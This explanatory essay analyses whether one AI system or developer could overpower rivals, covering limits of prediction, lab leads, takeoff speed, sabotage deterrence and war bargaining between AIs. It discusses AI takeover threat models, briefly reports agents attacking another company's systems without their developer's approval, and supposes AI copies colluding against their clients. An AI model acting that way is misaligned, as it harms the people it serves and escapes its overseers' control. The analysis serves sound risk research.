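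Past claims about what AI can't do have been poor predictors of its later limits. Models could barely solve any problems from a school mathematics competition in 2024, won Olympiad gold in 2025, and began solving open problems in 2026. OpenAI then announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which had been unsolved for decades. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, about four times the previous record. Less than two months later, Astra doubled that score in the Standard harness.

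However, every one of these gaps was in work with clear answers. That is good reason to expect AI to master the checkable parts of AI research, but much weaker reason to expect equally fast progress in management or diplomacy. Patel's best evidence that broader ability will follow is that GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, including things that nobody scores. He expects automated research to produce another advance of that size in a single year. If he is right, a system that was only good at research at the start of that year could have general ability by the end.

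## Could any system know everything?

A system could match people at every kind of intellectual work and still not know most facts about the world. The idea of a mind that knows them all goes back at least to 1814, when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire past and future from them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say that much talk of unlimited AI assumes Laplace's picture, and argue that this assumption is false however much computing power a machine has.

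### Facts that thinking can't supply

Someone has to look in a closed drawer to learn how many coins are in it, because reasoning alone can't reveal the number. Ord makes the same point about science, where even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments.

A better reasoner can choose better experiments, but there is a limit to how much this saves. Ten yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and picking out one of a million equally likely theories takes about twenty, however clever the reasoner is. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. Researchers have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug is still safe after five years of use, unless they know of an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

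Other questions have definite answers that no general method can find. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Suppose someone had a checker that always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered, so no checker can be right about every program. A strong AI could still settle the question for a huge number of programs.

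Some problems can also be solved by a computer in principle but not in any useful time. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to finish. Somebody might discover a shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists. An attacker can also steal the key from its owner without doing any computation.

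### What chaos does to forecasts

Laplace's intelligence also needs perfect measurements, because in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every τ days, an initial error E₀ grows to

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/τ)

after t days. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E_max, so it lasts for

T = τ × log₂(E_max/E₀)

A large improvement in measurement extends a forecast only a little, because the forecast's useful length grows with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times as precisely delays failure by log₂ 1,000, or about ten, doublings, which is about 20 days.

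In theory, forecast errors for large weather systems take at most about two days to double. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models, with Google DeepMind's GraphCast among the slowest. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) compared pairs of GraphCast forecasts that started from nearly identical conditions and found a doubling time of only about one day.

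| Measurement improves by a factor of | Extra days if errors double every day | Every 35 hours | Every 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 million | 20 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 44 | 60 |

Better measurement may extend forecasts even less than this. Small errors in the atmosphere may grow faster than large ones, and *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that if they grow fast enough, no improvement in measurement can extend the forecast past a certain date. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. Infinitely many halvings would then add only four days, for the same reason that Solomonoff's infinite series of doublings ended after four years.

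Nobody knows exactly how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) gives the traditional limit as two weeks. The study of GraphCast found that forecasts could stay useful for about 30 days from ideal starting conditions, but forecasters have no way to identify those conditions in real time. Small errors grow more slowly at first in GraphCast than in detailed physical models, so GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

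Chaos can make other systems unpredictable much sooner. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. An error the size of an atom grows as large as the bumper after twelve bounces. Measuring a thousand times as precisely would let us predict only about four more bounces.

But good pinball players avoid having to predict those bounces by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp, where its path is predictable. In the LessWrong discussion of *you can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter generalizes that the more someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. If errors double every two days and a controller can measure and correct them every six hours, they grow by only about 9% between corrections. This works only for things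 the controller can influence, so it would help with running a factory or a military campaign but not with forecasting next month's weather.

Heninger and Johnson also grant that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but an insurer can estimate how many wet days to expect. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

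They suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether this affects a person's behaviour. Even if it does, a manipulator can often work with averages, as a fraudster does when writing to a million people without knowing which of them will reply.

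### Hayek and the man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt that one mind could know everything that matters. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is soon out of date.

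Hayek argued that a planner can't solve the problem by collecting statistics, because statisticians have to ignore small differences. They count a thousand tonnes of coal as one quantity, though its location, quality and delivery date matter to a factory. Planners therefore have to leave many decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot".

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users worldwide economise on tin without knowing why. The market can thus reach a result that a single mind with all the information might have reached. Hayek called the existence of such a mind "just conceptually possible", so his objection was practical, and technology can weaken it.

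For facts that a sensor can register, computers have made Hayek's argument far weaker than it was in 1945. A shipping company can track every vessel, and a shop's computer can record each sale as it happens. A planner with such records doesn't have to treat a thousand tonnes of coal as one quantity, because a computer can track each truckload.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, go further and expect advanced AI to produce larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this. According to Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, they expect this centralisation because AI lets headquarters coordinate far more local activity and obtain tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that some choices and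 conditions could still favour decentralisation.

Sensors are less useful for learning what people would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. A homeowner may not know the lowest price she would accept until a buyer makes an offer, and she has good reason to hide it from the buyer. Hayek noted that much local knowledge is useful only with the active cooperation of the person who has it. A central AI would have to buy that cooperation, compel it, or guess what the person knows.

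AI could also make the original problem harder. If millions of AI agents are trading, designing and negotiating, circumstances change much faster than when people did this work. A single AI with copies all over the world would face a version of the same problem among its copies, since light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. Copies that act faster than that must rely on what they know locally.

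### Two machines that predict each other

The limits discussed so far come from bad data, lack of time or the amount of computation required. The physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that there would be limits even without these problems. His results apply to any device that predicts, observes or remembers, however powerful it is and whatever the laws of physics are.

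His main result about pairs of devices relies on three assumptions.

1. Each device has a setting and ends with a conclusion, yes or no. Both conclusions must be possible.
2. To infer a quantity, a device must be able to answer, for every value the quantity could take, whether it has that value. For each such question, the device needs a setting that guarantees a correct answer in every possible history of the universe in which it has that setting.
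3. The two devices are "distinguishable", which means that any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other.

Under these assumptions, two devices can't each infer the other's conclusion. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be their conclusions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If the first device can infer the second, it has a setting with which it correctly answers "Is the second device's conclusion yes?", so then Y₁ = Y₂. If the second can infer the first, it has a setting with which it correctly answers "Is the first device's conclusion no?", so then Y₂ = −Y₁. By the third assumption, some possible history contains both settings. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either +1 or −1.

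Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can force another into any setting and correctly answer questions about that device's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

This means that if two strong AIs have independent settings, at least one of them will sometimes predict the other wrongly, no matter how much computing power they have. The theorem still allows one of them to infer the other perfectly. If their settings are linked, as they might be for two copies of one program that always receive the same input, the first result no longer applies.

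The theorem also has little bearing on predictions that are good but imperfect. Wolpert proves a bound for one simple case, in which each device has two settings, chosen independently and with equal probability. He scores accuracy from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, and the product of the two devices' scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, both could score 1/2 if each always answered one of the two questions about its rival correctly and guessed at the second. Each would then be right 75% of the time, averaged over the two questions, which would be very useful for forecasting a rival's next move. Real AIs have vastly more than two settings, so these exact figures don't carry over to them.

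Wolpert's results do not favour the single-AI scenario, although they allow at most one "universal device", which can strongly infer every other device and infer everything else under consideration. No computer that anyone could build would qualify, because a physical device of this kind would need infinitely many settings and could be universal only at a single moment.

### Where an explosion might stop

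The generation time limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go. Ord lists six other limits that could stop it.

- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner still has to experiment, can lose a game that starts out heavily against it, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
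- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of computing than some other kind of algorithm would.
- Training data may leave out a lot, especially context and things that people can't put into words.
- The first AI in the chain may have weaknesses that halt progress before it reaches any of these limits.

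Ord criticises discussions that tacitly assume an explosion would continue to the first of these ceilings, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. The explosion might stop far below that ceiling. The ceilings on chips and neural networks may be temporary, since an AI that got stuck on one design could look for another, though the search would take time and might fail. Two AIs with different designs could also get stuck at different levels, so rivals might not end up equal once their explosions were over.

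### Knowing more than the rest

Most of these limits don't protect a weaker opponent, because the opponent faces them too. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos restricts what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. The essay is right that such restrictions don't rule out a takeover, since a system can dominate its rivals by being sufficiently better informed and faster. The case against omniscience therefore refutes the popular image of an all-knowing AI, but not the more serious claim that one system could overpower everyone else.

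Even a small advantage can be enough if a system can use it often. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each encounter, and the encounters are independent and equally important. It has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 encounters and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Speed matters because a faster system can create more encounters. But the advantage doesn't add up this way if one or two decisions settle everything, or if a single mistaken belief affects every encounter.

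Limits on knowledge can still narrow the gap between the strongest system and everyone else. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, discusses how chaos affects arguments about AI risk. It considers skills with a low ceiling, those that even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't be very good at. If people were already near the ceiling in many important skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over them. Forecasting politics several years ahead could be one such skill. Writing software and finding security flaws probably are not, because an AI can test its work immediately and try again.

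Resources can also make up for a lack of intelligence. Ord's point about unbalanced games applies to chess, where a perfect player who started without a queen could lose to a strong human. An AI with excellent judgement but no money, factories or allies might start at a similar disadvantage.

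## Would one developer or one system leave the rest behind?

A system that is only slightly better than its rivals can still win by acting faster and more often, so a single AI could come out ahead without being all-knowing. It would need a lasting lead, though, and whether any developer or system gets one depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly others can copy the improvements.

### What counts as one

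Bostrom's singleton makes decisions as a single agency, but it can have many parts. A million copies of a model can be one agency if they follow a common plan and share a way of settling disagreements. A world government whose ministries disagree can also be one, as long as they reach decisions that every ministry carries out.

Copies of the same AI model act as one party only if they share an aim. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy to negotiate. The copies are two parties if each drives the hardest bargain it can for its client, but they are one party if both steer the deal towards a shared aim of their own, against their clients' interests. Common ownership doesn't guarantee a shared aim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI and its agents were not acting as one party.

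"One AI gets ahead" can mean that a model, a company, or a state gets ahead. Nearly all the data on leads is about models. We can use it to calculate which company was ahead, but not to tell whether anything inside that company makes decisions as a single agent. A developer could leave every rival behind and then lose control of its own system.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

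Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the rest behind. He argued that human inventors have to exchange ideas because they can't rewrite their own brains or merge them with their colleagues', but an AI that could rewrite its own code would need outsiders much less. He also doubted that AIs could easily trade improvements, since a component made for one design might not work in another. And he thought modest changes in a mind could have enormous effects, as the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests. A project that found a few of the right ideas might therefore go from unimpressive to unbeatable before anyone could respond.

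Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way. Most tools improve a little at a time, and whoever builds one relies on thousands of tools that other people make. He imagined a company called UberTool, which claims its tools are so good at improving each other that it can withdraw from the market, work in secret and later take over the economy. He argued that an investor should want very strong evidence before believing this. Hanson compared UberTool to the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, which built computer tools in the 1960s partly so that it could build better ones. The tools were brilliant and other companies adopted the ideas, but the laboratory did not take over any part of the economy. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did only a small part of the thinking that went into the next tools, whereas an AI might do all of it.

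Whether one developer leaves the rest behind depends largely on whether progress comes from a few big discoveries or many small ones. If two laboratories share nothing and are equally likely to make each discovery first, the typical gap between them after N discoveries of equal value is about √N. After a hundred small discoveries, that is a gap of ten, such as 55 to 45. After four big ones, it is a gap of two, such as 3 to 1, which gives the leader three times as much as its rival. Hanson expected many small discoveries, while Yudkowsky thought a few big ones might matter most.

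Developments since 2008 have supported Hanson's view of trade more than Yudkowsky's. Most leading language models are transformers, a design that Google's researchers published for anyone to use. Improvements also pass between systems with different internal designs, because a developer can train its model on text that a rival's model wrote. Yudkowsky's view of where ability would come from has held up better than Hanson's. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984, and thought that AI would need a great deal of such knowledge. Language models acquired most of their knowledge through a general method of learning.

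Neither record settles the original question, since no project has yet run its research without people. In Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, Hanson still expected AI to fragment rather than unite. He said the world "has always been fragmented, because coordination is just very hard", and he didn't think people would get better at it fast enough for AIs to coordinate easily across the globe.

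### How long the takeoff lasts

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares the length of the takeoff with the leader's lead over the runner-up. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and in other technological races between states the gap has often been a few months to a few years. If an AI takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. He thinks either could happen in a takeoff of months or a few years.

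A decisive advantage doesn't have to lead to a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use the bomb to impose a world government. Bostrom suggests that an AI might be less restrained. Human governments are often unsure how strong they are, dislike large gambles and need the support of their own officials and citizens. An AI with one goal and many obedient copies might have none of these difficulties, though nobody has shown that the copies would stay obedient.

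Christiano argued for a more gradual path in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, and people will already be using it. The better system will then arrive in a world full of slightly worse systems, and of companies and armies that have learned to use them. He doesn't accept the comparison with chimpanzees, because evolution was never selecting for the ability to build technology. Developers are trying to make AI useful at every step, so they are less likely to stumble on a huge gain nobody was looking for.

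This makes a surprise takeover less likely, but it doesn't make the competitors equal. World output can grow smoothly while the same company stays in front. The argument also assumes that people put each generation of AI to work fairly soon, and the 2026 survey of executives suggests that firms have been slow to do so. If laboratories use new models for their own research long before the wider economy adopts them, a powerful system could arrive without the years of fast growth that Christiano expects to come first.

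### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as able as the rival, however much both improve.

If growth is singular, the same three months become worth more and more. With an exponent of 2 in the standard growth equation, and a leader that would pass every finite level at month 24, the leader's ability at month t is proportional to 1/(24 − t) and the rival's to 1/(27 − t). The ratio between them is

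(27 − t)/(24 − t) = 1 + 3/(24 − t)

The table also shows that if no doubling can take less than a month, the leader leaves the singular path at month 22 and doubles every month from then on. The rival does the same three months later.

| Month | Doubling every four months | Singular growth | Singular growth until doublings take a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
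| 21 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 23.5 | 1.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 24 | 1.7 | No limit | 6 |
| 25 and later | 1.7 | – | 8 |

For the first nineteen months, the lead gives a smaller advantage under singular growth than under steady doubling. A rival watching the gap would have little reason to worry until quite late. The gap rises more steeply with a lower exponent, because growth has to be faster near the end to reach the same blow-up date. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, every figure in the singular column is squared, so the leader is 16 times as able as the rival at month 23 and 49 times as able at month 23.5.

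The cap in the last column is 2^(lead ÷ shortest doubling time), so it is very sensitive to the shortest doubling time. A three-month lead is worth at most a factor of 1.4 if that time is six months, 8 if it is one month, and about 8,000 if it is one week.

A minimum generation time, which Ord thinks very likely, caps a leader's advantage only if the gain per generation is also limited. If every generation takes at least a month, a leader three months ahead is at most about three generations ahead. Those three generations multiply ability by 8 if each one doubles it, but by 1,000 if each one increases it tenfold. If the gains keep growing, so does the gap. Judging a lead measured in months therefore requires knowing how many generations it covers and how much each one adds.

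For now the steady column is the better guide, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A factor of 1.7 is a commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how a developer could use it to overcome all opposition.

### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, far longer than any later model. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

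Many of those models were OpenAI's replacements for its own earlier ones, so the leading company changed less often than the leading model. The lead passed between companies nine times in that period, by the release dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. OpenAI led for about 80% of the days between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, and its longest unbroken run lasted seven months.

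One company has led most of the time, though never by much. The table shows how long it took another company to match the scores of a few of its models.

| OpenAI model | Released | First match from another company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
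| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

The 216 days for o3 overstate its lead, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after only 84 days. Small differences on the index mean very little. In the edition used for this table, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, with error ranges that overlapped almost completely, and in another edition it was 0.3 points behind.

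According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. When o1 came out, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. By this rule, its time horizon would be nearly three times as long. Five weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and the gap fell to three points, which would make o1's time horizon about 1.5 times as long as R1's.

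By November 2026, competition among the leading AI systems was as close as ever. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test on real office tasks that included the two highest-scoring models on the index, apparently Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

Other developers are further behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, which is nearly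 seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

Later evidence is mixed. When Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best closed models had passed its score only 19 weeks earlier, although a lag is always shortest on the day of a release. Epoch AI reported in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more in a conflict than what most benchmarks measure. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

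These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic had several in the autumn of 2026, so a public ranking from then could have missed the real leader or understated its lead. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, which is another reason to think they are weaker than they look.

Comparing the leader's head start with the length of a software explosion, as Bostrom does, leaves the outcome open. The leading companies have mostly been one and a half to seven months apart since 2024, and the explosion would last months even in the faster forecasts. The leader might finish before its closest rival had properly started, or the two might go through it at almost the same time.

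### How followers catch up

OpenAI tried to keep its method for making reasoning models secret. When it released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, it hid most of their reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 outscored both of them 130 days later, in January 2025, and DeepSeek published the model along with a description of its training. A company can't sell a product without showing competitors that its method works, and knowing that is a large part of discovering the method.

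Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its model took the top place from OpenAI's. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its first models, released in July 2026, scored about as well as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier. So a new company could get within a year of the frontier in about a year and a half, but only with a lot of money and experienced people.

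Stealing a finished model can be faster than repeating the research, because the model is a set of files that can be copied. Stolen designs saved the Soviet bomb project a lot of work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A thief still needs enough chips to run the stolen model, and has to steal again when the next generation comes out.

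Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. Distillation is cheap and requires no access to the stronger model beyond its answers, but it helps developers keep up with a leader more than overtake it, because the new model mostly gains abilities the stronger one already has.

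Most of these routes depend on the leader selling access to its best model. If it stops, rivals can't learn from the model's answers and may not know that a new method exists. A company whose AI had become very good at AI research would have a strong motive to stop selling access. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the details would help other developers go faster. If that is true, the company has methods that others lack and believes others could copy them once they knew about them.

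Keeping a model internal is expensive, however, because sales pay for chips. A rival that keeps selling a slightly weaker model can use the income to buy more of them. Giving up that income makes sense for a leader that expects the explosion to be short and expects to keep its secret. If the takeoff lasts several years, it looks like a poor bet unless a government or very patient investors cover the cost.

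### Chips and states

Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times its 2023 rate of $433 million a year. A newcomer would need enormous wealth or a government's backing to match that spending.

This shuts most companies out of the race, but it doesn't determine which of the rest would win. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If those rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third in one year and about fourfold in five. Differences of this size matter over a decade, but hardly at all over the few months a fast takeoff would last.

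The gap between countries is larger. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A country can build many data centres, so this ratio doesn't measure the gap in total capacity between China and the United States, but it does show the effect that limits on chip sales can have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the strictness has varied, and Chinese developers have had to rely partly on domestic chips.

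Chips and software can partly replace each other, which makes it harder to judge who is ahead. If capability were simply efficiency times computing power, a leader with algorithms eight times as efficient would be no better off than a rival with eight times as many chips. That formula is too simple, as Cunningham and colleagues accept, but a company that is behind in research and has far more hardware may still be a more serious competitor than its ranking suggests. Other developers would be worst off if one developer led in both.

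State backing could produce a developer that leaves the rest behind. A government can merge its national laboratories, protect them from spies, and give them first claim on chips and electricity. It can also prevent one company from dominating by breaking it up or forcing it to share. Once a state takes control, the lead that matters is its lead over other states. The United States' lead over China has averaged seven months, well above the typical gap between the top American companies.

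### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might grow until the others no longer mattered, without having to defeat them. Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, examines this possibility. Economies that all grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of the total, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy's share increases without it breaking any rule or attacking anyone.

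The effect can be large even when two countries are equally good at everything and have the same policies. Suppose both follow the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and one starts out 1.5 times as large as the other, on course to pass every finite level at year 24. It will be twice as large as the smaller country after 12 years, three times as large after 18 years and seven times as large after 22 years. These dates are invented, and a real economy would hit limits first.

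The argument is weakest in assuming that each country grows on its own. Advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and on chip-printing machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. A country that seemed about to pull ahead of its suppliers would have to keep them willing to sell, probably by giving them a share of the gains, or spend years building its own factories and machines. Such trade spreads growth, much as Hanson predicted.

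The kind of intelligence explosion therefore matters. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and one that also expands chip production and the industry behind it. Software could improve inside one company's existing data centres, so a software explosion is the kind one company could most easily keep to itself. The other two need factories and suppliers in many countries, so they would probably involve more parties. They could also go much further, because a software explosion would run out of gains on a fixed stock of chips.

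### Would rivals let it happen?

A state that expected another to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters states from making a bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals can sabotage such a bid, first by spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, by physical attacks on data centres and power plants. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, and a state that knows this may decide not to try.

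Deterrence of this kind depends on a visible warning, and the lead calculation suggests there might be little. Under singular growth, a developer with a three-month lead is only 1.3 times as capable as its rival at month 12, less than the ordinary gap between two companies whose models double in ability every four months. The ratio reaches 2 at month 21 and 7 about eleven weeks later. A rival would have to detect the change, agree on a response and carry it out within those weeks. From outside, a data centre where AI is redesigning itself may also look much like one answering customers' questions.

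If the doubling time can't fall below a month, the gap stops growing at a factor of 8, so rivals would have longer to act, though against a much stronger opponent. Sabotage might also only delay the leader. A cyberattack that ruins a training run sets the leader back by weeks if the leader has kept copies of its earlier models and its methods, and the attacker risks a war. The threat of sabotage works best against governments. A company that doesn't believe it is making a bid for dominance, or a system acting without its developer's knowledge, may not realise that rivals would want to deter it.

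## Would several strong AIs fight, bargain or join forces?

Rivals may want to sabotage a leader before it gets too far ahead. But war destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Whether strong AIs would fight depends on what could stop them from making or keeping such a deal.

Whether strong AIs fight, bargain or join forces also depends on whose aims they serve. If governments or companies use AIs as weapons, advisers or negotiators, a war between the AIs is a war between their owners, who can call it off. If the AIs have aims of their own, their owners may be unable to stop a fight or to promise that one won't start.

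### Why rivals usually gain by settling

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight when they could agree on a similar outcome beforehand and avoid the losses of war.

Suppose two sides both want a prize worth 1. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would do 0.1 of damage to each side. The stronger side can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and the weaker side 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. If it gets 0.6, for example, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

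More generally, let p be the stronger side's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to the stronger and weaker sides. Both prefer peace if the stronger side's share, x, satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, but an AI might if its goal is worth little unless it gets nearly everything. Suppose the value of a share to each side is the square of its size, so that half the prize is worth a quarter as much as the whole. To match what they expect from war, the stronger side now needs 71% of the prize and the weaker side 55%, which is more than the whole between them. They could instead hold a lottery for the whole prize with 60:40 odds and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used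 lotteries to share out construction contracts. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AIs might end rivalries between great powers, proposes lotteries for AIs with incompatible goals. This wouldn't work for AIs that wanted to harm each other for its own sake, though the essay considers such AIs contrived.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might still fight. One is that they disagree about who would win. If each side believes it has a 65% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and would lose 0.1 by fighting, each expects 0.55 from war, and no split of the prize gives both that much. They can't settle the disagreement just by sharing what they know, because each gains by appearing stronger than it is. The other reason is that one side can't trust the other to keep a deal.

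### When the balance is about to shift

Suppose that the stronger side's chance of winning will soon rise from 60% to 90%. It could then expect 0.8 from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the weaker side at most 0.2. The weaker side can expect 0.3 if it fights now.

Both sides would be better off if the stronger one promised to keep to a 60:40 split forever and did so. But they face a commitment problem, because once the stronger side has become more powerful, it will want a larger share and nobody can force it to keep its word.

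If p₁ is the stronger side's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance later, the weaker side does better by fighting now when

p₂ − p₁ > c_A + c_B

In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) uses a similar model to show that the declining side stays at peace only if its own cost of war is high enough, which in the example means doubling from 0.1 to 0.2.

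Fearon warns that an expected shift in power isn't enough to explain a war, because the rising side could offer concessions immediately. How much these concessions help depends on how soon the shift comes. Suppose the prize yields its value evenly over ten years, and the rising side offers its rival everything until the shift and 20% afterwards. If the shift is fifteen months away, the rival gets 30% of the total value, as much as it expects from fighting. If the shift is only six months away, the rival gets 24%, which is less than it expects from fighting, and the rising side can't credibly offer more.

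### What changes when the rivals are AIs

AI could make power shift much faster. A lead doesn't create a commitment problem, however large it is, if the ratio between the two sides' abilities stays the same. If ability doubles every four months and one side is three months ahead, it is always 1.7 times as able as its rival. If we assume that its chance of winning equals its share of their combined ability, that chance stays at 63%. If ability instead grows as in the earlier singularity example, the same three-month lead gives it a 56% chance at month 12, 67% at month 21 and 88% eleven weeks later. Over those eleven weeks its chance rises by 0.21, just over the 0.2 that the two sides together would lose by fighting, so a rival that saw the rise coming would do better to attack first.

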